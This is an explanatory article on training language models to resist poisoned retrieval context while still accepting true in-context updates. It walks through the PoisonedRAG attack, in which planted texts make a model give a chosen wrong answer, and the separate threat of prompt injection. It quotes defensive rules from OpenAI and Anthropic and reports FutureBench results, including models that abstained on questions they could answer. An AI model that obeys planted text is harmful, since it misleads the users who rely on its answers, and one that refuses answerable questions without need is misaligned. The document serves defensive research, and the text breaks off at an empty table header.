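# Training language models to resist poisoned context without losing in-context knowledge updates

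## Poisoned context and in-context knowledge editing

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can answer many factual questions from that training alone, but it can also use text supplied with the question, and systems that search the web or a company's files before answering depend on this. If the supplied text is true and newer than the training data, it can correct an outdated answer. In-context knowledge editing (IKE) means changing a model's answer to a factual question by stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, the numbers that training sets. In a poisoned context attack, somebody plants false text that can change a correct answer to a wrong one in the same way.

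### Memory, retrieval and conflict

Parametric memory is what a model can answer from its weights, without supporting text in the prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores such facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its internal representation of the subject so that it would probably no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, much of the recovery came from states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The researchers could then edit a single layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

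A language model's training data end at a knowledge cutoff, and its parametric memory ends there too. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives April 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4. Anything that changed later is missing from the weights or present only in its old form.

*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes among its time-dependent facts the team of the American football player Tom Brady, who played for the New England Patriots in 2019 and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers in 2020. A model whose training data end in the summer of 2019 would answer from memory that Brady plays for the Patriots. If a user asks in the autumn of 2020, that answer is out of date, and adding a true passage from 2020 to the prompt, reporting that Brady has signed with Tampa Bay, corrects it. But if a user asks in the autumn of 2019, the remembered answer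 is right, and a made-up passage reporting that Brady has signed with the Chicago Bears replaces it with a wrong one. The two passages have the same form and contradict the same remembered answer.

Passages usually reach the prompt through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using text fetched from a document collection. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, describes two stages. In the first, an encoder turns the question and every document into vectors, and the retriever returns the k documents that score highest against the question on a similarity function such as the cosine. In the second, the model receives the question, those k documents and an instruction, and writes its answer. The similarity score measures relevance, not truth, and a passage in which Brady joins Chicago is as relevant to the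 question as one in which he joins Tampa Bay.

When memory and passages disagree, researchers speak of a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sets out the usual classification, which comes from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. A context-memory conflict is a disagreement between a passage and the model's parametric memory, as when the prompt holds only the Tampa Bay passage and the weights hold the Patriots. An inter-context conflict is a disagreement among the passages themselves, as when the Tampa Bay and Chicago passages both turn up. (The survey's remaining category, intra-memory conflict, covers a model that answers differently when a user rewords the question.)

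Neither kind of conflict is by itself a sign of an attack. New information is a common cause of context-memory conflict, according to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) traces inter-context conflict to noise and outdated documents as well as to deliberate misinformation. When passages disagree, models also let the order of the passages influence which one they favour, though order is not evidence of truth. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), seven models tested on 5,781 conflicting samples often failed to resolve the conflict and consistently leaned towards whichever evidence came first. *MillStone* (2025) reports that on ConflictBank, an earlier dataset, larger models favoured later evidence instead. The direction seems to depend on the models and the test.

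### In-context knowledge editing

Most earlier methods of changing a stored fact altered the weights, which costs computation for each edit and can damage other facts. Customers of a model that runs only as an online service cannot do it at all. Zheng and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt instead, after a series of worked examples, or demonstrations. Each demonstration states some other new fact, asks a question and supplies the answer that the model ought to give. There are three kinds. Suppose that the new fact in a demonstration is that the composer Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz:

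- A "copy" demonstration asks what Bussotti plays in the very words of the new fact, and the answer is jazz.
- An "update" demonstration asks the same thing in other words, and the answer is still jazz.
- A "retain" demonstration asks about another musician, Fritz Kreisler, and the old answer stands.

The full prompt holds up to 32 demonstrations in the ratio 1:3:4, so half of them teach the model what to leave unchanged. An automatic search picks examples that resemble the new fact. Suppose f is the new fact, y* is its answer and C is the set of demonstrations. The goal is to maximize P(y* | x, f, C) for any question x that f covers, and to keep the model's probabilities for any other question the same as they were without f and C.

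Zheng and colleagues judged success by three measures from Meng and colleagues. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) explains them with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed, meaning that after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". Generalization applies the same comparison to paraphrases, such as "The location of the Eiffel Tower is". Specificity measures whether neighbouring facts remain unchanged, so that after "The Louvre is in", the model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome".

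All three scores compare only two candidate answers, so a model can pass even when a third answer is the most likely. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the measures reliability, generality and specificity, and widens the second to include questions whose answers follow logically from the new fact. For example, Brady's move to Tampa Bay should change the answer to a question about his home stadium.

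The main results of Zheng and colleagues are for GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. The figures are percentages.

| What the prompt held besides the question | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| The new fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| The new fact and 32 demonstrations | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| The same, without "update" demonstrations | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
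| The same, without "retain" demonstrations | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |

One bare sentence stating the new fact was enough to make the model accept it almost every time. The demonstrations were useful because they limited the damage to other facts. With the bare sentence, the model kept the right answer for only 37.9% of neighbouring facts. For example, a model told that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might place the Louvre there too. Newer models behave much the same way. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, found that a bare edit succeeded in every case on Llama 3 8B but left specificity at 49.4%, against 84.4% with the full set of demonstrations. Somebody must build new demonstrations for each fact, and they bring the prompt to about 960 tokens (words or pieces of words).

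Zheng and colleagues used CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records built by Meng and colleagues. They write that its edited answers "can sometimes be counterfactual", but Meng and colleagues deliberately collected false facts. Earlier tests often used edits that already had a high probability under the model, which made editing look easier than it is. False statements start from a low probability, so they test the method harder. This is a sensible way to measure how well an edit works, but it means that the standard evidence for in-context updating is evidence that models accept falsehoods. A model that compared "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" with its memory and still answered "Paris" would fail on efficacy.

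Zheng and colleagues also ran two smaller tests closer to ordinary use. One gave GPT-J a series of dated facts, such as a player's team in one year and then the next. On average, the model kept 88% of the probability it had first given to the oldest fact, while a method that rewrites the weights kept almost none. A model can thus be updated with Brady's move without losing the fact that he played for the Patriots in 2019. The other test, on 100 cases, replaced the one-line fact with a longer Wikipedia text in which the new answer had been swapped in. Generalization, measured on the target questions, fell from 95 to 75, and specificity, measured on the neighbours, fell from 77 to 73. Without demonstrations they were 65 and 64. A retrieved passage looks more like these texts than like a one-line fact, so the near-perfect efficacy in the table probably overstates what retrieval achieved with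 a model of that generation. Because the texts were doctored encyclopaedia passages, they also resemble poisoned context.

### The poisoned context attack

PoisonedRAG made the danger to retrieval systems concrete. Zou and colleagues imagine an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and who can add a few texts to the collection that the system searches. The attacker might edit a Wikipedia page, put up a website, or work for the company that owns the documents. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can neither read the rest of the collection nor query the model. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker cannot access the retriever either. The attack leaves the model's training data and weights unchanged, unlike older data poisoning, which corrupts a model during training.

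For the attack to work, the retriever must rank a planted text among the top k for the target question, and the model must produce the attacker's answer when given that text alone as context. Comparisons with cruder attacks support this. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, random character strings tuned to the retriever were retrieved almost every time but changed the answer in only 1% of cases, because they contained no claims. False passages written to produce the attacker's answer, but not tuned to the retriever, succeeded in 69% of cases and failed mainly because the search missed them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the search returned nearly all of these untuned passages, and the attack succeeded every time.

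The full attack did better still on Natural Questions. With five planted texts per question and no access to the retriever, it made the model PaLM 2 give the attacker's chosen wrong answer to 97% of the target questions. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set built from Bing searches. The three collections held about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million clean texts, respectively. Each figure comes from 100 questions with short factual answers. A response counted as a success if it contained the attacker's answer, and checking the responses by hand gave similar figures. With no attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly.

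These numbers are less surprising than the size of the collections suggests. The attacker planted five texts, the retriever passed five texts to the model, and nearly all of those were planted. The model seldom saw a true passage alongside the false ones, so the experiment mostly measured context-memory conflict. When Zou and colleagues let the retriever return more than five texts, the model also received clean passages and the success rate fell. The models tested are also old. *DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that stronger recent models may resist a passage that merely asserts a conflicting answer, though more sophisticated passages can still mislead them.

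A planted document can contain an instruction instead of a false fact, such as an order to give a particular answer to a particular question. This is prompt injection, and Tran and colleagues treat it separately from corpus poisoning, in which the document serves as misleading evidence. The two need different defences. A model has no need to follow instructions in a retrieved web page, so developers can train it to ignore them and lose little. But training it to ignore factual statements in retrieved pages would defeat the purpose of retrieval.

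### What updating and poisoning share

Models follow some passages that contradict their memory much more readily than others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in an existing text, and models kept to their memory 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. However, fluency is a weak guide to truth, because attackers can write fluent passages too.

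In-context editing and the poisoned context attack both depend on this readiness to believe the context. *Dialectical Alignment* (Yang, Su et al., 2024), which proposes a training method for this problem, argues that a model that trusts its context more is easier both to update and to poison, while a model that favors its memory over the context resists both.

*How to Make LLMs Forget* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense against in-context edits that someone might hide in a user's prompt. Special trained tokens, placed between the edit and the question, make a model disregard what came before and answer from memory. On several models, the tokens recovered the original answer in more than 80% of cases. The edits came from CounterFact, the same dataset Zheng and colleagues had used, but they had counted accepting the new answer as success, while this experiment counted rejecting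 it. Both scores are reasonable for their purpose, but no model can do well on both just by trusting its context more or less overall.

The Brady example gives the same result. A model that always follows the passage will correctly say Tampa Bay in 2020 but wrongly say Chicago in 2019, while one that never follows it will say the Patriots both times, which is right only for 2019. Stronger models may resist crude poison by checking each passage against memory, but if memory is their only check, news from after the knowledge cutoff will fail it too.

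## Deciding when a passage should change the answer

Before training a model to handle conflicts between memory and context, developers must decide what it should answer in each case. They also need to know how well any model could do with the evidence in its prompt.

### The four cases

The model's memory and the passage can each be right or wrong, which makes four cases. The table shows the correct response in each case for the Brady example, in which the model's training data end in the summer of 2019.

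| Date of the question | Answer from memory | Answer in the passage | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | Patriots (right) | Patriots (right) | Patriots |
| Autumn 2020 | Patriots (wrong) | Tampa Bay (right) | Tampa Bay |
| Autumn 2019 | Patriots (right) | Chicago (wrong) | Patriots |
| Autumn 2020 | Patriots (wrong) | Chicago (wrong) | Neither: admit doubt or search again |

When the model's memory and the passage agree, there is no conflict to resolve, though both may be out of date. In the other three rows, the passage contradicts the remembered answer in the same way, so the table defines the target behavior but doesn't show how the model can reach it.

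Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, define situated faithfulness as a model's ability to answer correctly whether or not the passage is correct. They score it as the average of accuracy with true passages and accuracy with false passages. They assume that a false passage cannot help a model with a question it could not already answer, which implies that accuracy with false passages cannot exceed the share of questions the model answers correctly from memory.

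Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without a passage. If it always follows the passage, it gets 100% with true passages and 0% with false ones, an average of 50%. If it ignores every passage, it gets 60% with both. If it could always tell true passages from false ones, it would get 100% and 60%, an average of 80%. To score higher, it would need to answer more questions correctly without a passage or receive better passages.

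The score has two limitations as a training target. It gives no credit for admitting doubt when memory and passage are both wrong, so a developer who wants that behaviour has to reward it separately. It also weights true and false passages equally, although how far a model should trust a passage depends on how common false ones are. If only 1% of passages were false, always following them would give 99% accuracy, while ignoring them would still give 60%.

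### Weighing a passage against memory

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how. Let A be the remembered answer and B the answer in the passage. In its odds form, the rule is:

P(B | passage) / P(A | passage) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(passage | B) / P(passage | A)]

The prior odds, P(B) / P(A), compare the probabilities of the two answers before the model reads the passage. The likelihood ratio, P(passage | B) / P(passage | A), compares how often a passage asserting B would appear if B were true with how often it would appear if A were true.

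Suppose that memory gives A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.02, with the remaining 0.03 spread over other answers. The prior odds of B over A are about 0.021. Suppose also that the passage would assert B with probability 0.6 if B were true, since a search does not always find the news. The result then depends on how often such a passage would appear if A were true:

- At a rate of 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 60 and the odds of B over A rise to about 1.26. The model should accept B.
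- At a rate of 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 12 and the odds rise only to about 0.25. The model should keep A.

The break-even rate is about 0.013. Even at 0.01, B has a probability of only about 55%, compared with 44% for A, if false passages for B are just as rare when some other answer is true. A good response would give B and mention that the model's answer without the passage is A.

The rate of false passages includes honest mistakes as well as attacks. If attackers targeted one question in twenty, always with answer B and always successfully, their passages alone would bring the rate to 0.05. Zou and colleagues found that an attack on a chosen question nearly always succeeds, so the rate depends mainly on how many questions attackers choose, which developers cannot easily count. The rate also differs between sources. A team will seldom announce a transfer that did not happen on its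 own website, while anybody can post one on a fan forum. A sentence that justifies a new answer when it appears on the website could therefore be insufficient on the forum.

The prior odds should change with the age of the memory for facts that can change, such as a player's team, but not for fixed ones, such as his birthplace. If its training data are a year old, a model might lower its probability for the Patriots to 0.70 and raise its probability for Tampa Bay to 0.10. A passage from the less reliable source, with a false-passage rate of 0.05, then gives odds of about 1.7 in favour of Tampa Bay. This adjustment lets a model accept news from after its knowledge cutoff and still reject a false claim about something settled long before. It requires today's date and a reasonable estimate of how quickly different kinds of facts change.

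Accepting B whenever the odds exceed 1 makes sense if both mistakes are equally harmful. If the question is about the safe dose of a drug, giving up a correct answer might be five times as harmful as keeping an outdated one. The odds would then have to exceed 5. With the original prior odds, that requires a false-passage rate below about 0.0025.

Practical methods replace these probabilities with rough estimates. One fixed rule that Huang and colleagues tested keeps the remembered answer if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. Another compares the probability the model assigns to its own answer with the probability it assigns to the passage's answer after reading the passage, and picks the answer with the higher probability. Neither rule accounts for how often such passages are false. A model can be very confident about which answer a clearly written forgery supports,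 but that confidence is no evidence that the answer is true.

Huang and colleagues also tried warning the model that the passage might be wrong and letting it reason about which answer to trust. On GPT-4o, this beat the fixed rules and improved accuracy by up to 24.2 points over supplying the passage alone. On the much smaller Llama 3 8B, the fixed rules did better. Weaker models seem to lack the skill of judging when to trust a passage, which is a reason to train it.

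### Five copies are not five witnesses

In the attack by Zou and colleagues, the model usually received five planted passages that all supported the same wrong answer. A model that treated them as independent would multiply their likelihood ratios. Even with the less reliable source, where each ratio is 12, the product is 12⁵, or about 249,000, which would raise the odds of B over A to more than 5,000 to 1.

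That multiplication is valid only if the passages are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. A single attacker breaks this condition. Suppose that A is true and that there is a 0.05 probability that an attacker has targeted the question, in which case all five passages assert B. The probability of seeing five such passages is then 0.05, but multiplying as if they were independent gives 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million.

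If true reports also come as a block, with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio for all five passages is still 12, and the odds stay at 0.25, as for one passage. If true reports instead appear independently, all five would assert B only about 8% of the time when B is true, so their agreement would be weaker evidence for B than a single passage.

Two independent sources, each with a ratio of 12, bring the odds to about 3, which is enough to accept B. The model has to count the independent routes by which the claim reached it. It can't reliably judge this from wording, because an attacker can have a language model write the same falsehood in five different ways, and honest news sites often reprint one agency's report. Two publishers that each checked with the team would be better evidence than twenty that copied one story.

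### The limit of judging by text alone

Even a model that reasons perfectly may be unable to tell true updates from false ones if the two kinds of text are too similar. The total variation distance measures how much they differ. Let P be the distribution of texts that carry true updates and Q the distribution of texts that carry false ones. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

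Now take any rule that reads a text x and accepts its claim with probability r(x). However clever the rule is,

(share of true updates accepted) − (share of false updates accepted) ≤ total variation distance.

This holds because the left-hand side is the sum of r(x) × [P(x) − Q(x)] over all texts x. The sum is largest when the rule accepts every text that is more common among true updates and rejects every text that is more common among false ones. It then equals the total variation distance.

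If the distance is 0.2, a model that accepts 90% of true updates must accept at least 70% of false ones. Suppose that 10% of true updates and 30% of false ones contain a slip, such as a date given with the wrong weekday, and that the texts are otherwise alike. A model that rejects every text with a slip accepts exactly 90% of true updates and 70% of false ones. If the model may accept only 5% of false updates, it can accept at most 25% of true ones under the general limit. In this example it can accept only about 6%, because most false texts contain no slip and look just like most true ones.

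P and Q have to cover many questions and many ways events could turn out. Anyone can now separate the Tampa Bay report from the Chicago report by checking where Brady went, but a model with an older cutoff doesn't have that information. Memory still helps with settled facts. A text that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome almost never occurs among true updates, so a model that has learned the tower's location well can reject it. The distance between P and Q is large for such claims and may be very small for recent news.

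An attacker can make a forged passage even harder to tell from a genuine one by copying a real transfer report and changing the team's name. Hidden instructions, a related attack, have also become less crude. The most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). A model that detects clumsy forgeries may therefore do no better than chance against careful ones, and further training on the same kind of text cannot raise its accuracy beyond what the differences between genuine and forged passages allow.

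Additional evidence can help a model tell true updates from false ones. Suppose that half of all true updates come from a team's own website, but only 2% of false ones do, because breaking into the site is difficult. If a model is given the source as well as the text, the distance between the distributions of true and false updates is at least 0.48. A second search or a phone call to the team would also add evidence. Admitting doubt adds no evidence, but it makes a mistake less harmful.

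### Factual correctness and context faithfulness

So far the target has been factual correctness, where the model gives the true answer. Some developers instead want context faithfulness, where the model answers as the supplied text does, whether or not the text is true. A model cannot meet both targets when a passage is false. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) counts only the factual answer as correct, even under prompts that give the passage priority. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains models to prefer a false passage's answer to the true one.

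Factual correctness is the right target when a model searches the open web to answer a user's question. Someone who asks which team Brady plays for wants to know his actual team, so accurately repeating a wrong search result doesn't help them.

Summarising a contract is different because the user is asking what that document says. Suppose a lease requires 60 days' notice, but 30 days is usual in the model's training data. The summary must give 60. The model may add that the period is unusually long, but it should not change the figure. The same applies to a novel in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, or to an article a student wants to criticise for its mistakes.

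Context faithfulness is also right when someone with authority over a fact stipulates it. An operator, a business that builds a product on the model, might write in its standing instructions that customers have 45 days to return a purchase. The model may remember an older page that gave 30 days, but the shop decides its own returns policy, so the model should answer 45. An operator can also set up a fantasy football game in which Brady plays for Chicago. It can't decide the safe dose of a medicine, and a false statement about the dose could hurt someone who relied on the answer.

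Context faithfulness is a reasonable general default if someone trustworthy chose the documents. It makes the model's answers easier to predict, lets the customer choose the sources, and keeps the model's outdated knowledge out of the answer. Many business systems search only documents that the company controls, but a search of the open web, or of a wiki that any employee can edit, offers no assurance that someone trustworthy chose the documents.

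Careful wording removes some of the conflict. If a user supplies the false Chicago article and asks what it reports, the model should answer "Chicago". If the user asks where Brady plays, the model can answer that the article places him in Chicago but is probably wrong. Developers therefore have to record what the user asked for in each training example, because they can't tell from a passage and a one-word answer which target applies.

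### Authority and source

A counterfactual edit, which states a false fact for the model to adopt, can be identical to a poisoned passage. For example, an operator could legitimately use "Tom Brady plays for the Chicago Bears" as a premise in a football game, and an attacker could plant the same sentence on a web page to mislead the model. Bi and colleagues tested their training on edits given as instructions and on doctored retrieved passages, and counted the false answer as a success in both.

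This causes a problem for anyone who combines such data with examples of poisoning. Suppose a training set contains 100 identical prompts, each with that sentence and the question about Brady's team. Half come from an editing dataset and have "Chicago" as the right answer, while the other half come from a poisoning dataset and have "Patriots". A model can't tell the two halves apart from the prompts, so under ordinary training to predict the answer, the best it can do is give each team a probability of one half. To avoid this, the prompts have to show who supplied the sentence.

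That information must come from outside the passage, because whoever plants a page can also label it an official announcement. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the application assigns every message a role, such as developer, user or tool. Roles can distinguish the operator's premise from the planted page, but not the true Tampa Bay report from the false Chicago report, since both arrive as search results. To tell those reports apart, the model needs to know which website published each one and how reliable the site is.

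OpenAI gives quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default, so the model should treat instructions inside them as information unless somebody with authority has told it to follow them. OpenAI also wants trust to depend on the source. In its example, an instruction file in a programmer's current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that some relevant tool outputs may carry implicit authority when this fits the user's intent.

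These rules mainly concern instructions. A model that doesn't follow instructions in a news report must still decide whether to believe the report. For factual questions, under the 2025 text, models should by default provide "evidence-based information from reliable sources", which amounts to factual correctness, but developers and users can override this default. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This problem is closely related, but it usually begins with the user's own question.

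One of OpenAI's examples comes close to weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. A user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered to say that two-factor authentication should be turned off. The model should notice that this contradicts normal security practice and ask the user before going ahead. The user's recommendation is evidence in favour of the page, but it is not enough to justify accepting such an unlikely claim.

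Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) classes search results and shared documents as "conversational inputs". Claude should treat instructions in them as information and judge their content. It may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Operators, by contrast, may give Claude instructions as well as information.

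Both companies make trust depend on the source, and both are much more definite about instructions than about factual claims. Neither document gives a rate or a threshold at which a passage should overturn a remembered answer. Askell and Carlsmith, the main writers of Anthropic's document, say the company might write further guidelines on how to weigh search results of differing reliability. A developer who wants to train this behaviour has to decide how much trust each kind of source deserves and build that decision into the examples.

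## Measuring resistance and updating together

A model could pass a test containing only false passages by ignoring all of them, as Wu, Wu and Zou pointed out in *ClashEval* (2024). Their test therefore includes questions where the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. To learn whether a defence preserves updating, a developer has to measure resistance and updating on the same model, with the same questions and instructions.

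### The test procedure

Lai and Huang designed FutureBench to do this. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run a no-context probe, in which the model answers each question without a passage and may decline. A question is "known" for that model if the answer is correct and "unknown" if the model gets it wrong or declines.
2. Pair the question with three passages. The true one supports the right answer, the false one supports a planted wrong answer, and the insufficient one covers the topic without giving an answer.
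3. Ask the question again with each passage, under fixed instructions.
4. Label each response as adopted (it gives the planted answer), correct, abstained or other error.
5. Report false-answer adoption and true-passage accuracy side by side, split by known and unknown questions and by whether the event came before or after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Lai and Huang had the model Gemini 3 Flash write all three passages in the same news style and at similar length, so that style and length would not reveal which passage was which. A program then checked that each passage contained the answers it should and no others. This check catches many mistakes, but it misses passages that contain an answer without supporting it.

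The insufficient passage tests whether a model abstains when it lacks the answer. In the probe, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (November 2025) correctly answered only 4.6% of the questions about events after its cutoff. With an insufficient passage, it abstained on only 59.7% of them, so most of its other answers were probably wrong guesses. Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from answers about dated events, reports refusal rates after the cutoff from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A test that counted abstentions as ordinary errors would hide this difference.

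Splitting by event date requires a margin around the cutoff, because a model may have information about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Lai and Huang's earlier events end in April 2024 and their later ones begin in November 2024, while the stated cutoffs of their six models fall between June and October 2024. This gap is still slightly too narrow for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data run through November.

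An event's date can also differ from the date of the fact in question. One item from April 2026 asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Another asks how long Boko Haram's insurgency had lasted by April 2026, which a model can work out from the starting year. Only the probe catches such cases, so a test needs the probe as well as the date. A single correct probe answer can still be a lucky guess. Asking several times in different words would be more reliable but take more compute.

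Finally, the judge, the language model that assigns the labels, needs checking. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, so Lai and Huang had GPT-5.1 relabel 200 responses, 50 from each category. The two models agreed on 92.0% of the labels overall but on only 80% for the "other error" responses. They agreed on 99.4% of a further 6,314 responses, but about 95% of those were plain adoptions, which are easy to label.

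No humans checked these labels. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) checked a similar judge against human labels. Two doctoral students labelled 200 responses and agreed on 76%, and a third person settled the other 48. The judge matched the final labels in 92.5% of cases. With error rates like these, a gap of one or two percentage points between two defences could come from the judge's errors.

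### Results from FutureBench

FutureBench has 3,629 English questions about news events, 1,827 from the earlier period and 1,802 from the later one. Lai and Huang mainly compare two prompts. "Baseline" lets the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and tells it to give the answer it believes if the two conflict. "Verify" tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and to abstain if it isn't, but also makes the passage "the primary basis for your decision". The table gives percentages for Baseline first, then Verify.

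| Model | False-answer adoption, earlier events | True-passage accuracy, earlier events | False-answer adoption, later events | True-passage accuracy, later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 → 86.8 | 77.4 → 55.9 | 93.4 → 89.0 | 82.7 → 63.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 → 86.8 | 82.9 → 65.0 | 88.8 → 76.9 | 82.0 → 62.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 → 91.6 | 84.2 → 65.8 | 94.1 → 94.0 | 86.6 → 82.4 |
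| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 → 74.8 | 92.3 → 62.5 | 92.0 → 91.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 → 87.0 | 85.8 → 64.2 | 80.5 → 94.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6 → 60.9 | 71.6 → 56.0 |

Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the planted answers about earlier events and 92.0% of those about later ones. Memory explains most of the difference. In the probe, the model answered 1,422 of 1,825 earlier questions correctly (two of the 1,827 lacked complete labels). It adopted the false answer on 33.1% of those and on 76.4% of the rest. It had almost no memory of the later events, and the passages named no source. It gave the right answer with 86.9% of true passages and the planted one with 92.0% of false passages, so it showed no sign of telling true passages from false ones.

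Verify made GPT-5.1 worse on both measures for earlier events. With false passages, switching from Baseline to Verify moved 599 questions into adoption and 13 out of it, a net rise of 32.1 percentage points. The model had answered 552 of those 599 questions correctly under Baseline. With true passages, it lost 550 correct answers, 536 of which became abstentions.

Both failures can affect the same question. Under Baseline, o4-mini correctly named the America First Caucus as the group that Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in 2021, whether the passage it read was true or false. Under Verify, it abstained when the passage was true and answered "Freedom First Caucus" when the passage was false.

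To find out whether the check or the priority rule caused the harm, Lai and Huang ran two more prompts on the 902 most recent questions. "Passage-first" gives the passage priority without a check, and it raised adoption in all five models tested. For o4-mini, adoption was 82.3% under Baseline, 97.3% under Passage-first and 95.6% under Verify, so the priority rule caused the harm and the check reversed only a little of it. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 90.7%, 96.7% and 79.2%, so the check lowered adoption by more than the rule raised it. The prompts also differ in wording, so this separation of the two effects is approximate.

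Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show why adoption should be reported with a second figure. Verify cut the model's adoption on later events by more than ten points, but it did so mostly by making the model more reluctant to answer. Of the 247 responses that stopped giving the planted answer, 243 became abstentions and only four became correct. True-passage accuracy also fell by 15.6 points.

### A warning that favours memory

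Lai and Huang also tested an "Adversarial-Aware" prompt, which warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge when the two conflict. It worked well on earlier events, reducing GPT-5.1's adoption from 33.1% to 12.9% on known questions and from 76.4% to 54.1% on unknown ones, or from 42.7% to about 22% overall. The prompt restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that Verify had displaced. True-passage accuracy changed by less than one point in all five models.

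The result on recent events is less encouraging, and Lai and Huang measured it only for o4-mini. On the 902 most recent questions, adoption of false answers fell from 82.3% to 75.2%, and true-passage accuracy fell by 2.5 points. If adopting a false answer and losing a right one are equally harmful, the change is a net benefit only when more than about 26% of the passages are false, because 2.5 / (2.5 + 7.1) is 0.26. Few search systems are likely to have that share of false passages across all topics, though an attacker can reach it on a chosen question.

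The instruction to trust memory could also do more harm when a fact has changed than when an event is new. A question about a new event often has no older answer for the model to prefer. In the Brady example, a model that remembers the Patriots and follows the instruction will reject the true report from Tampa Bay.

Two other prompts that favour memory gave mixed results on the same questions. "Knowledge-Anchor", which has the model answer from memory before looking at the passage, left adoption at 84.1%. "Soft", which asks the model to weigh both sources, lowered it to 69.0%, the lowest figure for o4-mini. But Lai and Huang never ran Soft with true passages, so we can't tell whether it makes the model better at rejecting false passages or just less likely to trust any passage.

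### Confidence and yielding

Wu and colleagues had earlier measured memory by degree instead of splitting it into known and unknown. They took 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and news, and altered the answer in each supporting document by small or large amounts. For the models that reported token probabilities, they measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer each model gave without the document.

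The more confident a model was in its remembered answer, the less often it followed the document. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across subjects, so a rise of ten percentage points in confidence went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in the rate of following the document. This response is weak, since even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the rate by only 45 points. Under Bayes' rule, a model that is nearly certain of its remembered answer should keep it when most ordinary passages contradict it.

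The plausibility of the false answer also mattered. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg. The model rejected a document that gave 300 mg but accepted one that gave 45 mg. An attacker would choose a plausible figure like 45 mg, so a test with absurd false answers will make a model look safer than it is.

Wu and colleagues also found that one model can resist wrong documents much better than another while still updating from correct ones about as often. When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time.

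One version of the rule that picks whichever answer the model is more confident in ranks each confidence against its usual level. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also kept a wrong answer despite a correct document in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%.

### Four kinds of updating test

The use of a true passage depends on what the model already knows. A full test of updating needs the four kinds of case in this table, where the model's training data again end in the summer of 2019.

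| Kind of case | Example | Correct response | Failure it can reveal |
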